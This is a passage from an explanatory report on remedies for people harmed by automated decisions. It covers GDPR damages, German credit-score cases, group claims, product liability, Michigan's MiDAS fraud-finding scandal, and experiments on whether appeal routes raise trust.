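Judges have been less deferential in other cases. Winmill went through Idaho's data almost record by record. The Court of Appeal in London also looked closely at the UK's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, which bases each month's payment on earnings reported that month. If a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the system could count two salaries in one month and none in the next. Four single mothers lost money because of this. The government argued that changing the automated system would be difficult and expensive, but in 2020 the court held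 that the government's failure to fix the problem was irrational.

The claimants in London could explain the fault in two sentences, while the Houston teachers asked a judge to assess a disputed statistical method. Judges are also used to deciding whether someone had a fair chance to respond and whether an authority has misread the law. So a claimant will usually do better to argue that the software applies the wrong legal test, or that she could not check its result, than to argue that the model is inaccurate.

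The drawback is that a poor system can survive a legal challenge if the authority is open about it. If SAS had published its whole method and data, the Houston teachers could have checked their scores and would probably have lost their strongest argument. A teacher whose score was correctly calculated could still have lost her job because of a crude measure.

### Duties that apply before anyone complains

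Some of these problems are easier to prevent than to litigate. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since April 2020, requires them to assess a system's likely effects before using it and to publish the results. The assessment puts the system into one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Requirements become stricter as the level rises, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people when decisions are automated, explain those decisions, and tell people how they can challenge them.

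Jensen would benefit from most of this, but the directive is an internal government policy and gives people no right to sue if a department ignores it. It also covers only the federal government, while Canada's provinces run most health care and social assistance.

The UK has a national standard for publishing information about the algorithms that public bodies use. Leslie wants Parliament to make compliance a legal duty, so that people would not have to discover each system for themselves. In France, since July 2020, a fully automated administrative decision is void if it does not state that an algorithm made it. This gives authorities a strong reason to disclose their use of algorithms, because one missing sentence could invalidate thousands of decisions.

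Publication helps only if someone reads the information and can act on it, and it cannot reveal what an authority never tried to find out. Keller and Drake note that freedom of information laws cover only information that authorities already hold. Idaho had never checked how many people its software left with too little money, so no request for documents could have produced that figure. Both Winmill's order and Canada's directive deal with this by requiring the authority to test its system.

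## Correction, compensation and group claims

Correction, a new decision and compensation each have their own procedure. If Ana Ruiz's bank deletes the false court judgment from her file, she may still want a new decision and compensation for the more expensive loan she took out elsewhere.

| Remedy | Who benefits | Who usually has to start the process |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected record | The person, in later decisions too | The person, by asking whoever holds the data |
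| New decision | The person | The person, through a review, tribunal or court |
| Repayment | People who lost money because of the decision | The person, a group acting for them, or the deployer itself |
| Damages | People who prove a loss | The person or a group, usually in court |
| Order to change the system | Everyone the system would affect later | A regulator or campaign group, sometimes one person |
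| Fine | The state | A regulator, often after a complaint |

The GDPR requires the bank to correct Ruiz's data and normally to tell any organisation it has passed the data to. But if the false entry came from a credit agency, Ruiz should ask the agency to correct it too, or the next lender may receive the same entry.

A fine punishes the deployer but does not compensate the decision subject, so Uber's drivers receive none of the €825 million. Some breaches also bring no fine, because under EU case law a data protection authority can fine only those that are intentional or negligent (Wery, 2023, *RGPD : l’amende est réservée aux violations fautives du règlement*). The authority may also decide that a breach needs no sanction at all (Wery, 2024, *L’autorité de contrôle est-elle obligée de sanctionner une violation du RGPD ?*). Member states can exempt public bodies from fines, and Belgium has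 done so. An adviser to the CJEU thinks privately run schools with state subsidies fall outside the Belgian exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*). A benefits office would presumably be exempt.

### Claiming damages under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets a person claim compensation from a deployer that breaks the regulation. She has to prove a breach, damage, and a causal link between the two.

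Suppose Ruiz paid €600 in extra interest on the loan she took out elsewhere. The breach is fairly clear, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the bank gave her a stranger's debt. The €600 is material damage. To prove the causal link, she has to show that the bank would have approved her loan without the false entry. Only the bank can easily check this, by rescoring her. Tomasz Nowak could not prove the link if he earned €15,000, because his lender would have refused him even with a correct file.

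She does not have to prove the bank was careless. The law presumes the bank was at fault unless it can show that it was not in any way responsible.

People can also claim for non-material damage, such as distress. The CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) concerned a job applicant at a German bank. An employee meant to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to one of the applicant's former colleagues. He said he felt humiliated and feared that the news would spread in his industry. A first court awarded him €1,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because it did not count humiliation as damage.

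The CJEU held that a breach alone is not enough for compensation, but that fear and annoyance can count as damage, however minor, if the person proves that he has these feelings and that the breach caused them. The court also repeated that compensation under Article 82 exists only to make up for the damage. A victim therefore gets no more for a deliberate breach than for a careless one that did the same harm. A small sum or even an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for the damage, but an order not to repeat the breach cannot replace compensation.

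The same judgment makes it harder to use the GDPR to change a system. The regulation gives people no right to a court order against future unlawful processing unless they also ask for their data to be erased, though national law may provide one.

The latest major ruling is the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (March 2026). A man in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter, soon asked for a copy of his data, and claimed compensation when the company refused. The company said he did this systematically to make money. The CJEU ruled that an organisation can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made the request with abusive intent. It also ruled that claimants get no compensation if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage.

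But the court also ruled that people can claim for damage caused by a wrongful refusal of access, including uncertainty about whether an organisation has processed their data. Ruiz might therefore have a claim if the bank ignored her request for her file, even before she could show that the loan decision was wrong. She would still have to prove the damage. Allnutt and Becker (2026) note in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* that someone whose claim relies on fear of future misuse must show that the fear is well founded.

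### Damages for an automated credit score

Neither of these rulings was about an automated decision. German courts have dealt with several claims over credit scores, and they disagree.

A woman in Bavaria applied to one lender after another for consumer loans of around €3,000, and each refused her. She sued the credit agency SCHUFA. The regional court's judgment, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), quotes her as saying she felt like an outcast. The court presumed that lenders who pay for SCHUFA's scores rely on them, and SCHUFA offered no evidence to the contrary. The court awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness that came from not knowing which data counted against her or what to do about it.

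The court awarded her nothing for the loans themselves, because the lenders might have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the law. But it ordered SCHUFA to explain how each item of data had affected her scores by stating what they would have been without it. An explanation like this would be almost ideal evidence for Ruiz.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* lists a similar award of €1,000 from another regional court and says that SCHUFA intended to appeal against both. Higher courts have mostly sided with SCHUFA, requiring proof that the score decided a particular case. In OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the claimant had only a vague suspicion that a score had cost him a flat. The judges pointed out that a landlord might have had a higher offer, and they would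 not make SCHUFA prove anything about other people's decisions.

Neither SCHUFA nor the applicant can know what a landlord was thinking, so this rule leaves the loss with the applicant, who has the least information. Ruiz is in a stronger position because her bank both held the false entry and made the decision.

The case most like hers is about an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA. In *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned a refusal of damages and sent the claim back for a new decision, three and a half years after a regional court first ruled on it.

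### Why one small claim is rarely worth bringing

The woman in Bayreuth won €3,000 but had to pay three-quarters of the legal costs because she had asked for much more. Her share of the costs could well exceed the award. In another German case, a student sued her university over the monitoring of an online exam. The appeal court, the Thüringer OLG (2025), awarded her €200 and ordered her to pay 80% of the costs.

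Large awards usually require evidence of serious harm. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a claimant who lost a professorship offer and had medical evidence of damage to her health. Her claim was against an EU institution, under different liability rules.

The problem is easy to calculate. Suppose the loser pays both sides' costs, *K*, and a claimant has a loss of *L* and a chance *p* of winning all of it. Suing is worth the risk if:

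*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*, or equivalently *p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If Ruiz would have to pay €2,000 after losing, she would need better than a 77% chance of winning to justify a claim for €600. If she were claiming €3,000, a 40% chance would be enough. This calculation ignores her time, the stress of a court case, and the fact that few people want to bet €2,000 even at fair odds.

Now suppose the bank's name-matching rule cost 2,000 borrowers €600 each, or €1.2 million in total. If they risk €100,000 in legal costs by suing together, each person's share is €50, and about an 8% chance of winning would justify the case.

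### Group claims in the EU

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. The organisation can also claim compensation for them if national law allows. Member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, but this power does not cover compensation.

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every EU member state to let approved organisations sue businesses on consumers' behalf for breaking certain EU laws, including the GDPR. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice and can claim redress such as compensation or repayment. Consumers normally do not risk paying the costs of the case.

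The directive protects only consumers. Ruiz could benefit as a customer of the bank, but an Uber driver who lost an account or a claimant who lost a benefit would generally need another kind of group action.

Member states can choose whether consumers have to join a claim or are included unless they opt out, and this can determine whether a claim is affordable. If only 5% of the 2,000 borrowers joined, 100 people would share the €100,000, each risking €1,000 to recover €600. Automatic inclusion avoids this, but it can bind people to a settlement they never heard about. An outside investor can take over the risk in return for part of the award. If the investor took 30%, Ruiz would keep €420.

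Group claims work best when everyone's loss has the same cause and is easy to measure. The bank could rescore all 2,000 borrowers without the false entries and calculate their extra interest. Distress is harder to claim for as a group because the CJEU requires proof that each person suffered it.

An organisation can also lose by asking for too much. The BGH's *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025) concerned an attempt to stop a mobile phone company from passing customers' data to SCHUFA. The BGH held that the proposed ban was too broad because it would also have covered lawful transfers. Even specialist organisations have large backlogs. noyb, an Austrian privacy group that offers collective redress, lists 890 cases on its website, of which 408 are pending.

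When a very large group is harmed, it may be better to compensate people without requiring them to claim. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports on a cyberattack that exposed data Latvia's road traffic authority held on 1.2 million people. Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the CJEU, said that all of them had a right to compensation and that the responsible institutions should work out how to provide it. She also warned that the state's resources would not be enough. Paying each person €100, for example, would cost €120 million.

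### Liability for faulty software

Ruiz has a claim under the GDPR because the bank broke a data protection rule. If the bank's data were correct but its software were bad, she might have to rely on general liability law, which would usually require her to prove that someone was at fault. Fault is hard to prove when the bank bought the software and neither she nor the bank can see how it works.

The European Commission tried to make such claims easier in 2022 with a proposed AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault influenced the system's output, provided this was reasonably likely. The proposal was not meant to cover harm from decisions made by a person whom an AI system had only advised, such as a loan officer who looked at a score. The Commission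 announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The European Parliament and Council adopted a new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, in 2024. It applies to products first sold or used after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a bank with its own scoring model.

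The rules on evidence would also suit decision subjects. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

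But the directive does not count a wrongful refusal as damage. It covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability. Ruiz's €600 loss is purely financial, so she could not recover it even if she proved that the software was defective.

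Personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so someone who became clinically depressed after a wrongful refusal might have a claim for therapy and lost earnings. She would still have to show that the software was unsafe, because the directive's test is the safety people can expect from a product, not how well it does its job. A credit model that is merely inaccurate may not count as unsafe. The directive is much more useful to a hospital patient whose condition worsens because faulty software put him at the bottom of a waiting list.

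These limits exist because a single faulty model can cause small financial losses to millions of people, and a manufacturer that had to cover all those losses without being at fault might be unable to get insurance. The directive also does not affect other claims, including those under Article 82 of the GDPR. The people left without a good claim are those whose data the deployer handled lawfully and whose only loss is money.

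A deployer and its supplier can blame each other for harm. Colorado's 2026 act requires courts in discrimination cases to divide responsibility according to each company's fault. The act also generally voids contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own part in the discrimination, though the rest of the contract can still stand.

### False fraud accusations in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. If an employer's records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person questions, often to an online account they no longer checked. Someone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

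The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its cases. Of 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, about 34,000 (85%) were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but they may have been involved more often in stronger cases. Unlike most overturn rates, these figures do not depend on who chose to appeal.

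People who had lost money brought a class action in 2015, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they were too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but held that people had only six months after the state took their money to give notice of a claim. Many had missed this deadline. When the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement of the case, it acknowledged that the ruling had reduced the number of people who could receive payments.

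The same court did not confirm until July 2022 that they could seek money from the state. The legislature set aside $20 million that September, and the parties announced a settlement in October. A judge gave preliminary approval in January 2023 (State of Michigan, 2023). Final approval followed a year later, and the State of Michigan (2024) promised payments in the first quarter of 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began and more than ten after the first accusations.

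Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the class at about 3,000 people, so the $20 million settlement averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* quotes their lawyer as saying that everyone in the class would receive more than they had lost. People who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would get substantially more.

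The settlement was therefore generous to those it covered, but there were about eleven wrong findings by MiDAS alone for every person in the class. The agency had refunded about $21 million after its own reviews, so some people outside the class got money back. But a refund does not compensate someone for years without the money, or for a bankruptcy. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) mentions a woman who objected at the final hearing because her claim had been denied. The judge congratulated the lawyers on a full recovery for everyone the Supreme Court's limits had allowed them to represent.

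A separate federal lawsuit sought only changes in how the agency worked. It settled years before the damages case, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agreement made the agency's new practices binding. Michigan later decided to spend $78 million to replace MiDAS, almost four times what it paid the class.

### Private lawsuits or a public authority alone

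Some laws, such as Colorado's, leave enforcement entirely to a public authority. The main argument for this is that an authority can demand documents, examine a whole system and act for people who do not know that software harmed them. It can also apply one standard, whereas different German courts have awarded anything from nothing to €3,000 in compensation for a credit score. Businesses add that a right to sue encourages people to manufacture claims, as the optician in *Brillen Rottler* alleged.

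The case for private lawsuits is that an authority may lack the staff or the will to act. It may be especially reluctant to act against another part of the same government, and in Belgium it could not fine public bodies. In Michigan, the state itself had made the false accusations, and a lawsuit made it pay damages. Invented claims are a real danger, but the CJEU has now made clear that courts can reject them individually, so they are a weaker reason to stop everyone else from suing.

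Neither method reliably makes it cheaper for a deployer to prevent harm than to cause it. Suppose fixing the name-matching rule would cost Ruiz's bank €200,000. If only 1% of the 2,000 wronged borrowers sue and win, the bank pays €12,000 in total. Courts cannot raise those awards to make up for the other 99%, because GDPR compensation cannot be punitive. A €2 million fine would exceed the cost of the fix, but if the bank thinks the chance of one is only 5%, it expects to pay €100,000 and still saves money by doing nothing. A group claim for all 2,000 borrowers with a 50% chance of success would add €600,000 to the bank's expected costs, making it cheaper to fix the rule.

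The two methods can also support each other. Under the Representative Actions Directive, consumers can use a regulator's final decision as evidence in their own claim, which saves them much of the cost of proving a breach. But they may have to wait years for the decision to become final.

Regulators can also order companies to pay people directly if the law allows it. In December 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank Wells Fargo to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion to customers, who did not have to sue for their share. Among other failings, the bank had wrongly refused thousands of people changes to their mortgages, and some of them lost their homes.

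## Experiments on whether an appeal route raises trust

If missing remedies cause distrust, people should trust an automated decision more when they can appeal against it. The most direct test of this prediction, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), went against it. This large online experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal for unfavourable content moderation decisions. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt they had. None of the forms of appeal improved any of these ratings.

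The appeals that participants wrote suggest one reason. Many contested the decision itself, but some objected to moderation as such, to the use of software, or to the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about one post cannot settle those complaints. Vaccaro (2020) notes in *Configuration and control in social media systems* that people still wanted a human to look at automated decisions. People can apparently want a remedy even if being offered one does not improve their opinion of the system.

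The experiment is a serious problem for the argument that appeals raise trust, because it measured perceived trustworthiness, while the experiments with more encouraging results measured fairness or legitimacy. It doesn't prove that appeals have no effect on trust, since it may have missed a small benefit and another design might have worked better.

### A refused loan, with and without an appeal

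Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, who applies to a bank online and is refused a few hours later. Kim wanted to buy a house in some versions and to go on holiday in others. Some versions explained the refusal, and some said that a bank employee checked the software's decisions when its confidence was low.

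The story also had three versions of what Kim could do next. In one, the bank allowed no challenge, citing a lack of time. In another, Kim could object and send new information to the same system. In the third, Kim could ask a person who had not been involved before to make a new decision based on the original information. Each participant saw only one combination.

Participants then answered seven questions about the procedure, on a scale from −3 to 3. The questions covered whether Kim had a voice and could influence the result, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, accurate, correctable and ethical. The average of the seven answers was the score for procedural fairness. Both kinds of appeal raised it, by about the same amount. The researchers report the size of the effect as a partial eta squared of 0.14, which they calculate as:

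partial η² = variation due to the appeal / (variation due to the appeal + unexplained variation)

The effect of 0.14 is large by the usual convention in psychology, but part of it reflects only that participants had noticed the appeal. One of the seven questions was, in effect, whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and someone who has just read about an appeal will naturally say yes. The effect on that question alone was 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the question about voice. If an appeal raised only the score for correction, by three points, the average of all seven would still rise by 0.43.

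Appeals raised participants' ratings of Kim's voice and influence over the result, but on average participants still disagreed that Kim had either. The average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. The corresponding ratings for influence were −1.69, −1.21 and −1.30.

Each extra point participants gave the procedure for fairness was associated with an extra 0.87 of a point for the fairness of the whole decision. This is a correlation between two ratings by the same participants. Yurrita and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the appeal raised ratings of overall fairness, and they did not measure trust.

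The appeal raised ratings just as much when Kim had no explanation of the refusal, even though Kim would find it much harder to win an appeal without knowing the reasons. The data were about 13 times more likely if explanations made no difference to the effect of an appeal than if they did. Participants apparently gave the bank credit for offering an appeal without considering whether Kim could use it.

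Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and there was moderate evidence that it had none. However, the employee in the story looked only at uncertain cases, so participants may have assumed that nobody had looked at Kim's. Oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias. When the researchers asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. Another 39 thought software helped to remove human bias.

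### Appeals and the legitimacy of a company's decisions

A much larger set of surveys measured legitimacy, meaning whether a decision is proper by shared norms, which differs from both fairness and trust.

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each survey had between 384 and 538 respondents. They read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions by companies and used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The decisions concerned job applications, insurance claims, online advertisements, suggested songs and the removal of videos.

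The researchers varied the descriptions at random. Depending on the survey, a description could include a good or bad result for the person, a safeguard such as an audit or an appeal to a review board, and a questionable factor in the decision, such as the person's race or the day of the week. This let them estimate how many points each element added or removed.

The option to appeal made the most difference when the result was bad. Decisions with a bad result averaged −4.07 when respondents heard nothing about safeguards and 17.89 when the person could appeal. For good results, the average rose only from 33.23 to 35.83. This fits the idea that remedies matter because they limit losses, since a person who got the job has nothing to appeal against.

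The increase of 22 points probably overstates the effect of the appeal, because the two averages come from different surveys with different respondents. The survey that mentioned both results and safeguards allows a fairer comparison. In that survey, an appeal scored 8.33 points higher than merely telling people that software had made the decision, while a bad result lowered scores by 27.43 points. In a survey that mentioned safeguards but not results, an appeal scored 4.54 points higher.

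An appeal's advantage over a notice almost disappeared when respondents also read about questionable factors. In the two surveys that combined these factors with safeguards, an appeal scored only 1.10 and 1.65 points higher than a notice, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Among decisions that used race, the average score was −34.09 without an appeal and −31.94 with one. This fits the view that formal remedies can resolve doubts about competence but not about values. A person who learns that an employer used her race against her may want the employer to stop doing so, which an appeal about her own application wouldn't guarantee.

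Other safeguards did worse. Hiring a professional to oversee the software scored 6.49 points lower than a notice in one survey and made no clear difference in the other three. An assessment of the system's impact lowered legitimacy in two of four surveys. Audits had mixed results, which is slight evidence against the theory that visible rule enforcement reassures the public, though an audit that finds no problems is less visible than a large fine.

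These ratings are quick impressions of what had happened to a stranger. Respondents spent about ten minutes on each survey, or 20 to 30 seconds per description. The averages also mix serious decisions with trivial ones. Few people would appeal over an unwanted song, so an appeal route might matter more for jobs and insurance than the averages suggest.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

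| Experiment | What participants did | Compared with | Measured | Effect of an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Considered an unfavourable moderation decision and wrote appeals | No appeal | Fairness, accountability, trustworthiness, control | No improvement |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Read about one refused loan | A bank that allowed no challenge | Procedural fairness | Higher, partial η² of 0.14 |
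| Martin and Waldman | Rated 20 to 30 decisions | A notice that software decided | Legitimacy, from −100 to 100 | 1 to 8 points higher |

Perceived fairness is not the same as trust, so the choice of measure probably explains part of the difference in results. It cannot explain all of it, because the moderation experiment also asked about fairness and found no improvement.

Participants who read that the bank had no time for challenges had a reason to think badly of it, so some of the effect in the loan experiment could also be a penalty for openly ruling out an appeal. Actual refusal letters are more likely to omit any mention of appeals, and applicants may not notice the omission. A bank could avoid the penalty in the same way, but that would not help Ana Ruiz.

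Participants may also have started with different beliefs. The title *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* expresses the suspicion that the company will ignore an appeal. Someone who thinks this has no reason to trust the company more for offering appeals. Kim's bank was fictional, so participants had no bad experience with it and no particular reason to doubt it would reconsider.

Giving people direct control over the result has produced a clearer benefit than letting them ask for a review. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found that people who used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves saw the division as fairer when they could change it afterwards. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that this worked universally, because it let people realise that any decision has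 inherent limitations.

Few deployers can let people change decisions themselves. Housemates can rearrange who gets which room, but Ruiz cannot approve her own loan, and a platform is unlikely to let users reverse every removal of their posts. The experiment supports the idea that influence matters, but it is much weaker evidence about appeals in which the organisation keeps all the power.

### A say without influence

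Psychologists studied the difference between having a say and having influence long before anyone applied the question to software. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a performance target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all.

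Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke too late to influence it still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. This suggests that people value influence over a decision, and that they value a hearing even when it gives them no influence. The experiment therefore gives some support to both of the main explanations of why remedies might matter to trust, at least when people make the decisions.

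An appeal that cannot succeed is rather like the second group's chance to speak, except that those students had no reason to feel deceived. Tomasz Nowak would react differently if his lender invited him to send bank statements and he then found out that it had never intended to read them.

Experiments by the psychologist Robert Folger in the 1970s showed that giving people a say can backfire, which he called the frustration effect. People who have spoken and still get a result that looks unfair may conclude that the hearing was a sham, and end up less satisfied than people who had no say. The risk is greater when the decision-maker has an obvious interest in the outcome, or when others confirm that the result was unfair.

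A plausible explanation for the differing results of the loan and moderation experiments is that an appeal improves people's opinion of the process if they believe a reviewer will listen, but does nothing or makes things worse if they suspect a sham. Researchers could test this by telling one group of participants that a platform reverses 30% of the decisions users challenge, roughly the European figure, telling another group that it reverses 1%, and telling a third nothing about the reversal rate. If the explanation is right, only the first group should trust the platform more than people without an appeal do.

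People cannot always tell a working remedy from a sham, though. Vaccaro found that settings for controlling a social media feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Someone who loses an appeal is in a similar position because she sees only her own result. A bank that rejected every appeal with a polite, individual letter might keep its reputation for years if customers never compared them.

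### The reviews people prefer

Other studies examine which kind of review people would choose. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso used a choice experiment, in which participants repeatedly chose between options that differed in who conducts the review, how they conduct it and how long it takes. The researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered to participants.

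Yurrita and colleagues report that participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. When participants had to make trade-offs, the type of review and its speed mattered more than having a human reviewer. If so, many people in Ruiz's position might prefer a quick correction by software to a six-week wait for a loan officer. This challenges laws that require a human reviewer but let the review take months.

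In the same study, people thought a review that considered new information was fairer than the alternatives, and one reason they gave was that it let them have a voice. The loan experiment found no difference in perceived fairness between sending new information and getting a new decision-maker. The results probably differ because participants in the 2022 study could compare several reviews, while each participant in the loan experiment saw only one. A comparison is a good way to find out what people want, but an applicant normally sees only her own bank's process and may not know that a better one exists.

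People want a human reviewer partly for strategic reasons. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people expect a human to be easier to influence than software, which would improve their chance of a good result. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the review and make sure the reviewer understood them.

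The first reason supports the explanation that remedies matter because they limit losses. The second is closer to the idea that a hearing shows respect, although being understood also helps a person win an appeal. The link with desire for control is only a correlation, since researchers cannot assign people a personality.

A reviewer who is easy to influence may be inaccurate. An applicant with a weak case and a moving story has good reason to prefer a sympathetic human reviewer, but a lender can reasonably decline to provide one. The preference would be easier to defend in Nowak's case, where influencing the reviewer would mean getting someone to read a bank statement.

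The decision-maker's identity may also matter. Organisational psychologists often divide trustworthiness into ability (whether someone is competent), benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to acceptable principles). Yurrita et al. (2025) used this division to study automated policy enforcement. In interviews with 21 people, they found that the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data shaped opinions of the decision-maker.

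They then varied all three in an experiment with 223 participants, and only the decision-maker's profile affected the ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity. This experiment comes closer to measuring trust than the loan experiment did. It also suggests that describing a better model does little for an authority's reputation among people who doubt the person using it. But the experiment concerned the person who makes the decision, and a reviewer who comes in later might not benefit in the same way.

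People who design an appeal process themselves ask for more than a new decision. In June 2020, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine workshops with 33 people from groups that had suffered from content moderation: artists, LGBTQ+ users, and Black, Indigenous and other users of colour. Two-thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about a friend's experience. Most of the participants' proposals called for better representation of people like them, better communication or more compassion.

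The workshops began from real cases, and another case in the same paper explains why representation might matter. Facebook's software repeatedly suspended Native American users because it judged their names to be fake, and many appealed. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but he still had good reason to distrust the company because it did not change the system. He publicly asked what would happen to everyone else the company had discriminated against. Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

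### What imagined refusals leave out

In most of these experiments, participants lost nothing, partly by design. People tend to call a process fair when they like its result, so Yurrita and colleagues described a stranger's case to reduce that bias. They acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently if a bank had refused them personally.

An appeal route could raise trust more or less in real cases than in an experiment. A family about to lose its home would presumably care much more about an appeal than someone reading about Kim for a few minutes. But the family might also be angrier, and find an appeal insulting when the mistake was obvious from the start.

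Kim also never appeals. The loan and legitimacy experiments tested what people think when they learn that an appeal exists. This is important because most people affected by these decisions never use one. But the experiments cannot show what happens to trust after someone has looked for old bank statements, waited 75 days and received a form letter. They also don't include people who appealed and lost, who would be the most informative group.

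Repeated refusals could be particularly damaging. Suppose Ruiz starts out thinking it equally likely that her bank's appeals are genuine or a sham. A genuine process would correct an error like hers half the time, and a sham never would. After one lost appeal, she should put the chance that the process is genuine at one in three:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If she appeals over similar errors and loses each time, her estimate should fall to 20% after the second loss and 11% after the third. An experiment that ends when the participant first hears of the appeal measures only the participant's initial estimate.

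Findings from interviews with people who have been through real appeals are bleaker. Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* reports interviews with users who had lost posts or whole accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. The users found the platforms' automated appeals opaque and unjust, and often distrusted them along with the rest of the system.

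Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* (2024) looks at public services, where the losses can be greater. It studied how people in the north-eastern United States and rural southern India dealt with refusals of housing assistance, in cases that didn't involve algorithms. People faced serious barriers to contesting decisions and often relied on lawyers or charity workers for help. Kim's story leaves out this work. Its participants only have to read that there is a right to appeal, while using that right may take months of effort and require finding someone to help.

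Unlike experiments, interviews record real losses, but they tend to reach people with something to complain about and usually have no comparison group. The users who lost their accounts might have trusted Instagram even less without an appeal. Users who got a post back within an hour may never have thought of it as an appeals process.

The participants in the loan experiment were also English speakers from richer countries, and the respondents to the legitimacy surveys were paid Americans. Participants in the experiments from 2020 to 2023 were asked about AI before many of them had used it much. Opinions may have changed since, in either direction.

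A field trial could avoid many of these problems, but it would need to be large if an appeal mattered only to those who used it. Suppose an authority offers a new appeal to half of the people it refuses, chosen at random, and 2% of them use it. If their trust rises by two points on a ten-point scale and nobody else's changes, the average rises by only 0.04. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

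*n* ≈ 16 × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the trust ratings and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. If *s* is 2.5, detecting a difference of 0.04 would take about 62,500 people in each group. If knowing about the appeal raised everyone's trust by half a point, 400 in each group would be enough. A small trial could therefore detect the reassurance that an appeal gives to everyone but miss its effect on the few people who use it.

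## Trust in surveys and after failed government systems

Surveys include far more people than the experiments on appeals, but most also involve hypothetical systems. Government scandals involve real losses, but researchers rarely measure trust beforehand.

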